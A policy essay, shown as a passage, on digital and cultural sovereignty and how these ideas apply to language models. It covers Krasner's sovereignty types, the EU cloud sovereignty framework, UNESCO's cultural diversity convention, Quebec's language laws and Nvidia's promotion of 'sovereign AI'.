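# Digital and Cultural Sovereignty as Policy Concepts, and Their Application to Language Models and AI Systems

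## What does sovereignty mean when applied to digital technology?

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, an organisation or a people to make its own decisions about the digital technology and data it depends on. Governments first used the idea in disputes over who should run the internet, and later applied it to cloud computing, mobile networks and artificial intelligence. Cultural sovereignty is the claimed right of a state or people to shape its own culture and protect it from outside domination. Both ideas now come up in arguments about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most countries import these models, which also produce text about each country's history, language and customs. Governments, companies and communities that want more say over them often call their goal "sovereign AI", though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

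Sovereignty means supreme authority to decide within a domain, free from outside control. *Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, 2020) traces the idea from Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French philosopher who gave the ruler the final say, to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who gave it to the people. Over time, sovereignty became tied to territory, so that authority stops at a border. This is hard to apply to digital services because the user may be in Nairobi, the server in Dublin and the company in California, and each place has some claim to make the rules.

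### Four senses of the word

In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguished four meanings of sovereignty that people often confuse. Each has a digital counterpart.

*Domestic sovereignty* concerns the authority structures inside a state and how well they regulate what happens there. In June 2020 the British government abandoned a centralised coronavirus app that did not use the software interface Google and Apple had built for such apps. Italy and Germany had already done the same, as *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (Floridi, 2020) recounts. The British government had an undisputed right to run an app, but it lacked the practical means to build one without the two companies.

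*Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's ability to control the movement of goods, money, people, ideas and diseases across its borders. Krasner stresses that this is a matter of control rather than authority, since few people deny that states may manage their borders. The digital equivalent is control over the flow of personal data. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, because it found American guarantees about surveillance and security too weak.

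*Westphalian sovereignty* means that a state excludes outside authority from its territory. The name refers to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, though Krasner thinks the peace had almost nothing to do with the principle. He prefers "Vattelian", after Emmerich de Vattel, the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist who helped formulate it. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 conflicts with this principle. As the French news site ActuIA explains, the act lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data are stored in another country.

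A state has *international legal sovereignty* when other states recognize it as an equal that can sign agreements. China appeals to this kind of sovereignty when it argues that all countries have equal rights in administering the internet's basic shared resources.

Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", so a state can have some of these four kinds without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, yet no outside power was trying to run its institutions. The eastern European states of the Cold War had full recognition while the Soviet Union penetrated their governments. EU members used their treaty-making power to set up a common court with authority over them. Krasner also denies that there was ever a golden age in which states enjoyed all four. The claim that technology companies have taken sovereignty away therefore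 calls for caution, because states often had less of it than the claim implies.

### How states came to claim digital sovereignty

In the 1990s many people expected the internet to weaken the state. The best-known statement of that hope was John Perry Barlow's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), which treated online space as beyond the reach of governments. From about 2000 a milder view became influential, in which engineers, companies, civil society and governments would run the internet together by consensus, with no state in charge. Pohle and Thiel describe the later turn to digital sovereignty as a reaction against both views.

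China moved first, in June 2010, when the Information Office of the State Council published the white paper *The Internet in China* (2010). Its central claim was that within Chinese territory "the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty." Foreigners as well as citizens could use the network, but they had to obey Chinese law, which bans text that subverts state power, damages "state honor" or spreads rumours, among much else. The government also asked for an internet authority under the United Nations, in which states would take part as equals. The paper therefore combined a domestic claim to regulate content with an international legal claim to an equal voice in running the system. It contained little about dependence on foreign suppliers, which later became the main European worry.

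Europe took up the idea after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed in 2013 how widely American and allied intelligence services were collecting data. On 16 February 2014 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said she would talk to France about "safe communication networks within Europe", so that emails need not cross the Atlantic. The digital rights group EDRi quoted her in *Merkel wants “Safe Communication Networks” for the EU* (2014). Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest internet provider, had already proposed "Schengen routing", named after Europe's passport-free zone. Data travelling between two points in the zone would stay on cables and exchanges inside it. The zone excluded Britain, whose intelligence service figured in the disclosures.

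The plan drew criticism at once. In *Schengen Internet routing* (Seiffert, 2014), Dominique Petersen of the Institute for Internet Security pointed out that anyone using Facebook or Amazon sends data out of Europe anyway, and that the NSA could set up listening stations in Germany. Encryption would protect a message whatever route it took. Petersen also thought that Telekom would benefit greatly, though the company denied expecting significant extra revenue. The proposal never won enough political support. Pohle and Thiel find the reaction to Snowden's disclosures "slightly paradoxical" because he had exposed an excess of state power and the response was to demand more of it at home.

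Legislation then gave the argument more substance. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty*, a critical history of the term, singles out the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which bound companies outside EU territory, and China's Cybersecurity Law, which contained rules on keeping data inside the country. In 2019 France and Germany announced Gaia-X, a plan to link small European cloud companies through common standards so that they could offer an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

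Meanwhile, digital policy was merging with the wider EU idea of "strategic autonomy", the capacity to act in important policy areas without depending on other countries. The European Parliament's *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023* gives a rough chronology. Until 2016 the phrase was used mainly in defence. From 2017 it also covered protecting European interests against a hostile world, with Brexit, the first Trump presidency and a more assertive China in mind. The pandemic shifted attention to supply chains in 2020. From 2021 the idea spread to nearly every field of policy, just as officials began to replace the phrase with others such as "strategic sovereignty" and "resilience". The Parliament's 2020 briefing *Digital sovereignty for Europe* linked the two ideas by describing support for more "strategic autonomy in the digital field". In July 2020 the German government promised to make digital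 sovereignty a leitmotif of European digital policy.

Austria proposed a common declaration on digital sovereignty, and according to the Council of the European Union's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), all EU member states adopted it before a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The EU Member States' *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) is not legally binding and defines digital sovereignty in two ways. One is the ability of member states to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies. The other is the ability of people, businesses and institutions to act independently, "without undue reliance on external actors". A country could easily have the first without the second. Europe, for example, regulates American cloud companies but still depends on them.

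### Cyber, data and technological sovereignty

Several neighbouring terms circulate, and writers do not use them consistently.

*Cyber sovereignty*, or internet sovereignty, usually means a state's authority over networks and online content within its territory. It is the usual Chinese term, and Russia later adapted the ideas behind it. Pohle and Thiel also use "cyber sovereignty" for Barlow's opposite idea that cyberspace itself is independent of all states.

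*Data sovereignty* is authority over how data are stored, accessed and used. A state may claim it, often through data localisation laws that require certain data to stay in the country. The people the data describe may also claim it, as Indigenous peoples do. These claims can conflict. Pohle and Thiel note that governments justify localisation as protection against foreign spying, but that an unstated motive is often to give their own police and intelligence services easier access.

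*Technological sovereignty* concerns chips, software, networks, and the skills to run and replace them. *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty* (2020), from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, uses the term interchangeably with digital sovereignty. Activists instead use "technological sovereignty" to refer to free software and encryption that protect users from both companies and governments.

Pohle and Thiel sort claims to digital sovereignty by who is supposed to benefit. Some aim to secure infrastructure for the state, some to make room for domestic firms, and some to help individuals understand and choose the services they use. Claims on behalf of individuals are especially visible in Germany, where a federal research fund for "digital sovereignty" supports work on helping users deal critically with technology and their own data. A minister, a cloud company and a consumer group can therefore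 all call for digital sovereignty but want incompatible things.

### Jurisdiction, control and the ability to switch

For judging a particular service, it is more useful to divide sovereignty claims by what the claimant is asking for. *Jurisdiction* determines whose law applies and whose courts can give orders. *Control* is the practical power to run, inspect, change or stop the service. The *ability to switch* means being able to change suppliers without too much expense or disruption.

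Suppose the health ministry of an EU country keeps its email and files with an American cloud company, in a data centre inside the country. The ministry seems safe on the first question, because national law applies to the building and the data inside it. A local judge can order the company to produce a file, and the data protection authority can fine it.

But the company also answers to American law, and putting its servers in France gives France jurisdiction without removing that of the United States. PPC Land reports that in June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data in EU data centres would never go to American authorities. The inquiry had asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other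 public offices, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Microsoft repeated that it would challenge such demands, as Techzine reports in *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*, but it would still have to comply if it lost in court.

The company also controls the service, because its engineers install the updates and can suspend an account. The ministry can regain some control by holding the encryption keys itself, so that the company could hand over only encrypted files. This works well for storage but less well for services that have to read the data, such as search or a chatbot. Holding the keys also does not stop the company from switching the service off.

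The ability to switch suppliers depends on file formats, staff training, contract terms, and whether a comparable service exists. A ministry whose staff have used one company's tools for fifteen years may be legally free to switch but unable to in practice. Choosing a supplier from another country doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

| Arrangement | Whose law reaches the data | Who can change or stop the service | Can the ministry leave? |
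| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American company, servers at home | Home and US | The American company | Only if formats and skills allow |
| The same, but the ministry holds the keys | Home and US, though an order yields scrambled files | The American company | No easier than before |
| Local company running American software under licence | Mainly home | The local company day to day, the American one through updates | Often hard, because the software is the same |
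| Local company with its own closed software | Home | The local company | Possibly harder than before |
| Ministry's own servers with open-source software | Home | The ministry | Yes, if it has the staff |

The European Commission has tried to turn distinctions of this kind into a scoring system. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) set the terms for a purchase of cloud services by the EU's own institutions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Cloud providers see EU Commission set out its approach to ‘cloud sovereignty’*, noted that it covered only the Commission's own tenders but might foreshadow the then upcoming Cloud and AI Development Act. The framework grades each bidder on eight objectives, among them legal exposure, operations, supply chain and data, on a scale from 0 to 4:

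- Level 0: non-EU parties have exclusive control and non-EU law governs.
- Level 1, "jurisdictional sovereignty": EU law formally applies, but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties still have exclusive control.
- Level 2, "data sovereignty": EU law applies, but material dependencies remain and outsiders have indirect control.
- Level 3, "technological sovereignty": EU actors have meaningful but not full influence, and outside control is marginal.
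- Level 4, "full digital sovereignty": complete EU control, with no critical dependency on outsiders.

Level 1 officially describes the ministry's problem of jurisdiction without control. The framework also includes ease of switching suppliers, but lists it under operations, separately from the legal criteria.

A bidder's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. A company that reaches level 4 on seven objectives and level 2 on supply chain gets a 2. A weighted score then ranks the bidders that meet the minimum level, which the European Commission set at 2 for this tender. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published in 2026 after the tender ended, explains that this minimum allows a European provider to rely on foreign technology if its service would keep running after losing access to that technology, even without further updates or security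 patches. A hospital system could perhaps rely on such a service for months, but it would still depend on foreign technology.

The Commission also admitted that level 4 is "not today relevant", because Europe depends on outside supply chains for chips and other hardware. It suggested relaxing the level, at least temporarily. European buyers therefore cannot currently buy full digital sovereignty as the Commission defines it.

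### Is it a useful idea or a cover for protectionism?

The most common objection is that the word is too vague to guide policy, and the literature on the term offers good evidence for this. *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* reports that many scholars think the vagueness is part of the term's appeal, since politicians of every party can attach their own priorities to it. Pohle and Thiel conclude that digital sovereignty works more as a way of talking in politics than as a legal or organisational concept, and that most claims to it express aspirations rather than refer to existing instruments.

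The term's vagueness also invites a sharper criticism, that "sovereignty" is a respectable name for shielding domestic firms from competition. A 2020 ECIPE study argued that Europe had more to gain from technological openness and from setting standards jointly with the United States. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies with an interest in that conclusion, supported the study. The suspicion extends beyond American industry. In 2010 Neelie Kroes, then the European Commissioner for digital policy, called China's internet filtering a trade barrier that the World Trade Organization should examine. In 2025 the EU's governments felt the need to say in Berlin that their own version of sovereignty was not protectionism, and that self-sufficiency was "neither realistic nor desirable".

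According to Pohle and Thiel, a wide range of measures count as potentially protectionist in the American debate, including rules to protect privacy and combat disinformation, while Europeans and Canadians tend to define protectionism more narrowly and make exceptions for privacy and culture.

Floridi gives the best reply, which is that "sovereignty" refers to a real loss of choice. Markets discipline companies when customers can go elsewhere, but in much of the digital economy one or two companies take nearly the whole market, so customers have no real alternative and the companies have no real accountability. Floridi quotes David Cicilline, who chaired a US congressional hearing on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in July 2020 and said there that going elsewhere was "no longer possible". Governments lost choice in the same way with the coronavirus apps. Elected governments asked for a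 different design and did not get it, and Apple's Gary Davis told a European webinar that Apple and Google could disable the tracing system region by region when it was no longer needed.

Floridi treats digital sovereignty as a form of legitimate control, which comes in degrees. Companies decide the nature and speed of digital change because they make the products, while states can influence its direction through law. He warns against "digital sovereignism", the pursuit of national champions and home-grown copies of foreign successes, and prefers that EU countries pool their digital powers, as many of them did with their currencies.

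The loss of choice seems to me hard to deny, but it does not justify every remedy proposed in the name of sovereignty. Schengen routing would have sent traffic to European carriers, but the NSA could still have intercepted it. A contract with a national champion may settle jurisdiction but leave the ministry just as dependent on its supplier. A rule that every cloud company must let customers take their data away in a common format widens choice without favouring any country's industry. Critics are therefore right that the word "sovereignty" is vague on its own, but their objection loses most of its force once a government says whether it wants jurisdiction, control or the ability to switch, and from whom.

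Pohle and Thiel also worry that measures taken to protect sovereignty often create new means of control, which the state may use on its own citizens. I find this more serious than either complaint. The list of banned content in China's white paper is an example. A country can be free from foreign control without anyone holding its own government to account.

### How a language model is made and used

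Applying these distinctions to AI requires knowing roughly what a language model consists of, because different parties can hold different parts of it.

Developers start with very large amounts of training text, such as web pages, books and computer code. A component called the tokeniser cuts this text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A common English word is often one token, but a word in a language that the tokeniser's designers gave little attention may break into five or six, which makes the same message slower and more expensive to process.

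The model then learns to predict the next token. Given "The capital of Finland is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A large model has billions of weights or more, and what it has learned about Finnish grammar or the French Revolution is spread across them. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

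After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers fix that by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples of good answers or on people's preferences between answers. Fine-tuning shapes the model's tone and manners, and which topics it refuses to discuss.

Most developers adapt an existing model, called the base model, rather than train one from scratch. They may fine-tune it directly or first continue its pretraining, which means training it further to predict the next token in new text, such as a large collection of Swahili newspapers. Either approach usually costs far less, and the new model keeps much of what the base model's developers put into it.

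A model reaches its users in one of two ways. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so the company's machines process users' questions. The company can record those questions, change the model at short notice, raise the price or close a user's account. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and, within the terms of its licence, adapt it and run it on any machine that is powerful enough. The publisher cannot remotely delete a copy stored on a ministry's own computers.

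If the ministry uses a chatbot on an American company's servers, it faces all the problems of a foreign cloud again, because the company receives every question the ministry's staff ask. The ministry can avoid most of these problems by running downloaded weights on its own machines, but it still needs chips, which it almost certainly imports. It also rarely gets the training text, so it can run and adjust the model but cannot recreate it, and will need another developer's model when this one becomes outdated.

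## What do cultural and linguistic sovereignty claim, and where do they come from?

A ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own servers controls its chatbot in most practical respects, but the chatbot still learned about the country's history, manners and language from text that foreign developers chose. Claims to cultural sovereignty address this kind of dependence. Linguistic sovereignty is the narrower claim that a state or language community has the right to decide how people use, record and develop its language. Governments developed most of the arguments and nearly all of the policies in disputes over news, films, television and songs, decades before chatbots existed.

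### Cultural imperialism and the MacBride report

By the 1970s many former colonies had their own governments but still got most of their foreign news from a few Western agencies and much of their television from the United States and Western Europe. The American media scholar Herbert Schiller called this cultural imperialism and argued in *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976) that imported media drew poorer societies towards the values of the countries at the centre of the world economy.

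Delegates from these countries took the complaint to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. WACC's *The MacBride Report legacy and media democracy today* describes their evidence of an "almost one-directional flow" of information from rich countries to poor ones. In 1977 UNESCO set up a commission of sixteen led by Seán MacBride, an Irish Nobel peace laureate. Its report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), concluded that countries' different ways of organising communication deserved respect, and that there was "no place for the universal application of preconceived models". The commission wanted a new world order in communication, and the report's stated goals included "less dependence in communication flows" and more "cultural identity".

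The American and British governments condemned the report as an attack on press freedom. The commission had opposed censorship, but the suspicion was reasonable because many of the governments that wanted the new order censored their own newspapers. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain left a year later, partly because of this dispute, though both eventually rejoined.

Counts of imported programmes show who supplies them but not how viewers interpret them, a gap in the theory of cultural imperialism that still matters for AI. The flow of programmes between countries has also changed. Asia's share of the world's audiovisual service exports, even without counting China, rose from 6% in 2018 to 21% in 2022, according to UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026), a monitoring report on cultural policy. Nigeria makes about 2,500 films a year. But the Americas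 still had 47% of audiovisual service exports, and Africa had 1.3%.

### The cultural exception

Trade negotiators gave the idea a more durable form. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 already let countries reserve a share of cinema screen time for domestic films. In 1989 the European Community told member states to ensure, where practicable, that broadcasters gave most of their airtime to European works. The United States regarded this quota as a trade barrier and had a chance to remove it in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which extended trade rules to services.

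Europeans had reason to feel outmatched by American film and television. In 1993, American companies supplied 80% of the films and half of the television programmes in Europe, according to figures Van Harpen collected in *Mamas, Don't Let Your Babies Grow up to Be Cowboys*. The nineteen most popular films in Britain were American, and Kenneth Branagh's *Much Ado About Nothing* came twentieth. German films had 9% of the German market, while French films had 37% of the French market.

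The economics of film helps explain those figures. Almost all the cost of a film goes into the first copy. A studio that has recovered it in a large home market can sell the film abroad for very little and still make money, while a Danish producer has to recover the whole cost from Danes. Language models have a similar cost structure, although each answer also uses some computing power.

The United States held that a film is a product like any other. Grant's *'Jurassic' Trade Dispute* opens with Samuel Goldwyn's remark that nobody ever called it "show art". France replied that films express how a society sees itself, so a government may support them in ways it could not support steel. According to Bernier (1998), the Americans in a 1990 working group opposed any exception for audiovisual services, while the Europeans would make commitments only with a clause recognising the cultural character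 of these services.

The talks closed on 15 December 1993 without either side getting the clause it wanted. The Council of Europe's *European Public Film Support within the WTO Framework* calls the result a stalemate and a "de facto exclusion" of the audiovisual sector. Under the new services agreement, a country owes foreign firms market access and equal treatment only in the sectors it lists. The Europeans left audiovisual services off their list and reserved the right to favour some trading partners over others. The French communications minister called this "a beautiful victory", but legally it was less than the total exemption that European Sources Online describes. The "cultural exception" is a refusal to make commitments, which Europe has to repeat in every negotiation.

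Canada secured an explicit exemption for its cultural industries in its 1988 trade agreement with the United States, but if Canada uses the exemption, the United States may retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect.

### The 2005 UNESCO Convention

France and Canada then sought a treaty that would treat cultural policy as a right instead of a gap in trade law. The result was UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005). Under its principle of sovereignty, states have a "sovereign right" to adopt policies that protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions in their territory. These may include subsidies, public broadcasting, support for domestic producers and rules about language. The treaty also recognises that cultural goods are both economic and cultural in nature, as France had argued in 1993.

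UNESCO delegates approved the treaty on 20 October 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions (UNPO, 2005). The United States and Israel voted against it, and Australia, Honduras, Liberia and Nicaragua abstained. FICDC's *Getting it right for artists*, published by a federation of cultural organisations that supports the treaty, counts 152 states and the European Union as parties, with Canada the first to ratify.

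The Convention lists its human-rights principle before its sovereignty principle. Nobody may use the Convention to infringe rights such as freedom of expression, and the freedoms it says diversity depends on include people's ability "to choose cultural expressions." A government may fund domestic films under the treaty, but it cannot cite the treaty to justify jailing a critic or banning a minority's songs. Another principle requires equal respect for all cultures, including those of minorities and Indigenous peoples, but the sovereign right belongs to states. Indigenous nations that claim cultural sovereignty do so on other grounds, sometimes against a state that has ratified the Convention.

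Both principles are weakly enforced by design. No court hears complaints under the Convention, and disputes go at most to conciliation. The Convention also does not override trade law, because Article 20 leaves states' obligations under other treaties unchanged. China cited the Convention at the World Trade Organization to defend its limits on importing books, films and music, and lost in 2009.

A state that wants protection from trade rules must therefore still negotiate for it. UNESCO found that only 3% of the 269 trade agreements concluded since 2005, or about eight, explicitly mention the Convention. The newer digital agreements matter most for AI. The agreement Britain and Singapore signed in February 2022 covers data flows and restricts demands for a company's source code, but has no general cultural exception. A country that accepts such terms may later find it harder to favour local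 models or inspect foreign ones on cultural grounds.

### Language laws

Language policy is the counterpart of these measures and is usually stricter. France's Toubon Law of 1994 requires French in advertising, product instructions, employment contracts and the documents people need for their work. It also applies to software. In 2006 a French appeal court fined a subsidiary of General Electric more than €500,000 because its employees had to use software and manuals in English.

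Before the law took effect, the French Constitutional Council also limited its scope. The Council accepted that the state could require French but struck down the parts that would have made private citizens and broadcasters use officially approved French words. A company had to write in French, for example, but the government could not require it to write *courriel* instead of *email*.

Quebec's Charter of the French Language, passed in 1977, makes French the normal language of work, commerce and government in the province, and requires most immigrants' children to attend French-language schools. It originally banned other languages from most commercial signs. Canada's Supreme Court found in 1988 that the ban violated freedom of expression, but thought that requiring French to be more prominent could be justified. The UN Human Rights Committee also found against the ban in 1993, and Quebec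 changed the rule to require that French predominate.

Since 1997 the Charter has also required software to be available in French if a French version exists, with technical characteristics at least equivalent to those of other versions. Nearly every large model answers in French, so a chatbot has a French version in some sense. Judging whether that version is equivalent would require comparing the chatbot's reasoning and error rate in French with those in other languages, and checking whether it handles Quebec usage as well as Parisian usage.

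The province recently extended this approach to streaming. BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025) reports that Quebec's legislature unanimously adopted an act "affirming Québec cultural sovereignty" in December 2025. The act lets the government set minimum levels of French-language content on platforms such as Netflix and Spotify. *Québec introduces Bill 109 on discoverability of French-language content on digital platforms* notes that the bill as introduced also added a right to discover such content to Quebec's human rights charter. Cassels' *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio* (2025) reported that the act had no set date for taking effect.

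Quebec asserts its cultural sovereignty against the Canadian federal government as well as the American entertainment industry, and the act has already caused trouble with both countries' governments. French-language content on streaming services became an issue in the breakdown of trade talks between Canada and the United States in August 2026, though the Americans denied that French was a concern. In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online*, Geist (2026) expects the Canadian government to support a constitutional challenge to the act because broadcasting is a federal matter.

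"Linguistic sovereignty" has no treaty comparable to the 2005 Convention and no settled legal meaning. A government may use the term to mean its power to choose an official language, a language community to mean control over recordings of its elders, and a technology company to mean only that its model writes the language fluently. One of these can exist without the others. For example, a foreign model may write excellent Icelandic even if Icelanders have no say over the model.

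### Which of these policies work on a language model?

The four main instruments of cultural policy are quotas, subsidies, public broadcasters and discoverability rules. Lawmakers designed them for finished works that someone schedules, sells or catalogues, but a language model writes a new answer to each request.

Of the tools of cultural policy, quotas are the hardest to apply to language models. French radio stations must play a minimum share of songs in French, and EU rules require European works to make up at least 30% of an on-demand video catalogue. A regulator can check that a service with 10,000 titles has at least 3,000 European ones, but a chatbot has no fixed catalogue to count. If a user in Lyon asks in French for a summary of an American film, it is unclear whether the answer counts as French. Requiring a share of answers to mention French culture would make the chatbot worse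 at answering questions.

A government could instead set a quota for training text, but developers could meet it with repeated or machine-translated pages, and a larger share of text does not guarantee better answers. Regulators also have trouble enforcing ordinary media quotas on foreign companies. UNESCO found that 47% of the countries it examined had quotas for free-to-air television, but only 24% had them for subscription video. Among developing countries, 5% had quotas for subscription video.

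Generated songs and films create a different problem for quotas. If a quota considers only language, a streaming service might fill its French-language minimum with cheap synthetic songs without paying any francophone musicians. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to define qualifying works by who made them as well as by their language.

Subsidies transfer much better, because a government can pay for text, recordings, computing time or engineers as easily as for films. Latvia's national library, for example, has built a digital collection of 3.8 million items from more than 500 institutions. The collection could help a developer train a model on Latvian, but if it is freely available, foreign companies, which have more chips, can use it too. Film incentives can also benefit foreign companies. Colombia's rebates and tax credits attracted Netflix and Amazon and brought in over US$499 million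 of investment, but UNESCO warns that dependence on global platforms can push independent producers aside.

Public broadcasters can offer archives of speech and text in the national language, and experience of spending public money with some independence from ministers. South Africa's broadcasting rules direct money to independent programmes in African languages that earlier policy had marginalised. A public body could run a chatbot on a similar basis. The body's independence would need protection, since a minister who can influence the broadcaster's news could also influence the chatbot's answers. Only 57% of the countries reporting to UNESCO have a regulator that monitors the media's editorial independence.

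Discoverability is the chance that people come across and engage with a work they did not know about and were not looking for. Rules to improve it might require a streaming service to show local films on its home screen. These rules carry over to chatbot recommendations. A home screen might show forty films, whereas a chatbot asked for something to watch tonight may name three, so its choice matters more. A regulator could send the chatbot the same request a thousand times, in French and in English, and count how often it names Quebec films. This method works less well for a question about the causes of a war, because there is no agreed list of works to count.

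Existing laws may not cover even chatbots that only recommend cultural works. Quebec's act covers platforms that offer online audio and audiovisual services, and makers of smart televisions and connected devices, according to Blakes' *Bill 109 Passes*. A general chatbot that recommends a film but does not stream it does not clearly fit either category. In June 2026, L'Écho de Laval, a local news site, reported that a committee had concluded that Quebec needs its own AI strategy for culture.

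### What UNESCO has said about AI

An expert group known as CULTAI launched its report on AI and culture on 30 September 2025 at MONDIACULT, UNESCO's world conference on cultural policy, in Barcelona. *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, a summary by NEMO, a network of European museum organisations, lists the report's three main demands: AI systems should respect cultural sovereignty and creators' rights, governments should counter homogenisation and the dominance of a few platforms, and human creativity should remain central. The group also asked governments to include culture in their national AI strategies.

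Crismani (2025), in *The Risks of “Cultural Invisibility” in the Age of AI*, discusses the group's arguments at more length. One is the "data value divide", in which communities supply the stories, images and language from which models learn, while AI companies keep most of the profit. Crismani proposes public registers of the cultural sources used in training, procedures for consent, and returning some of the money to cultural institutions. Requiring consent is in tension with the group's other worry, that minority cultures will become invisible. A small language community that withholds its texts keeps control of them, but models will probably know its language less well.

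The CULTAI experts also warned of "model collapse". A model tends to produce common patterns more often than rare ones. If developers train the next model on its output, the rare patterns become rarer, and after several rounds many disappear. Unusual dialects and little-known customs would be among the first to disappear. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), but mainly where generated text replaced human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human text alongside the generated text avoided collapse. The danger is therefore greatest for languages with little human writing to keep.

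By 2026 UNESCO had shifted its focus to how little governments were doing. *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* describes a "regulatory vacuum" around generative AI and counts 148 AI laws worldwide, only one of which has culture as its main subject. That figure somewhat overstates the neglect, because general laws on copyright or transparency also affect artists. Culture ministries also seldom work with the ministries that make digital policy, which is stronger evidence of neglect. Of the 3,908 cultural measures that countries reported to UNESCO for 2021–2024, ministries designed only 214 together, and communications ministries took part in about 11 of those.

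None of these sources gives cultural sovereignty a fixed definition, and they use the term for different things. UNESCO, discussing Colombia, uses it for safeguards against dependence on foreign film investment. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, uses it for protection against the misuse of cultural material as training data, and Quebec's legislature uses it for the presence of French on Spotify.

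### Should governments protect cultures at all?

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raised a well-known cosmopolitan objection to cultural preservation in *Cosmopolitanism* and the essay *The Case for Contamination* (both 2006). He first argues that there are no pure cultures to protect. The traditional dress of Herero women in Namibia, for example, derives from what nineteenth-century German missionaries wore, yet it is unmistakably Herero. Policymakers who want to preserve a culture therefore have to pick one moment in a long history of borrowing and call it authentic.

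Appiah also argues that if young villagers prefer foreign music or want to leave farming, keeping their culture intact means limiting their choices. In Appiah's view, individuals have interests, and a culture matters because it matters to them. Appiah thinks the theory of cultural imperialism is condescending because it treats audiences in poor countries as blank slates. Researchers who watched people in several countries discuss the American series *Dallas* found that viewers interpreted it through their own values and family lives.

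The best liberal reply is the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). Kymlicka argues that people choose how to live from among options that their language and society make available and meaningful. If outside pressure destroys a minority's language, its members lose many of those options without having chosen to. He therefore accepts "external protections", which shield a group from the larger society's decisions, but rejects "internal restrictions", which a group uses to control its own members. The argument fits Quebec, whose French speakers are a small minority on a mostly English-speaking continent, better than it fits France.

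A second reply rests on law rather than individual choice. The two main UN human rights covenants of 1966 open with the right of all peoples to self-determination, which includes the right to pursue their own cultural development. One also gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life. On this view, a people does not have to show that its culture is pure or especially valuable before making decisions about it, any more than a country has to justify having its own parliament. But the covenants do not specify who speaks for a people, and often a government does so even though some of the people oppose it.

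Appiah's objection is strong against measures that remove choices, such as Quebec's original ban on English signs, but much weaker against measures that add them. Subsidising films in Wolof costs a Senegalese viewer who prefers Hollywood a little tax, but that viewer can still watch Hollywood films. Similarly, the objection could be weaker against funding a language model that works well in Wolof than against blocking foreign models.

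Language models may also weaken Appiah's reassurance about audiences. Viewers of *Dallas* knew they were watching Americans, and they argued about the programme with their families. A chatbot answers in the user's own language, often in private, and its answer about marriage or a national hero may not reveal where its assumptions came from. But users can challenge the answer or ask for another view, which viewers could not do with *Dallas*.

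## What do governments, researchers and companies mean by "sovereign AI"?

"Sovereign AI" is a loose label for AI over which a country or community has some stated degree of control, and most disagreements about it concern what that control has to cover. In November 2023 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own "sovereign AI". Governments, researchers and rival companies took up the phrase, and by 2026 they were using it for national language models, chip factories, data centres and laws that keep data in the country. Companies now sell sovereign AI partly by appealing to the fear that a foreign chatbot brings foreign assumptions.

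### How Nvidia spread the term

Huang made the cultural argument most directly at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. According to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog, he told the UAE's minister for AI that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". He advised leaders of developing countries to start by putting their language and cultural data into their own large language model, and called the work "not that costly" and "not that hard". VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories* quotes a more commercial version of the argument, that countries shouldn't export their knowledge and culture for someone else to "resell AI back to them".

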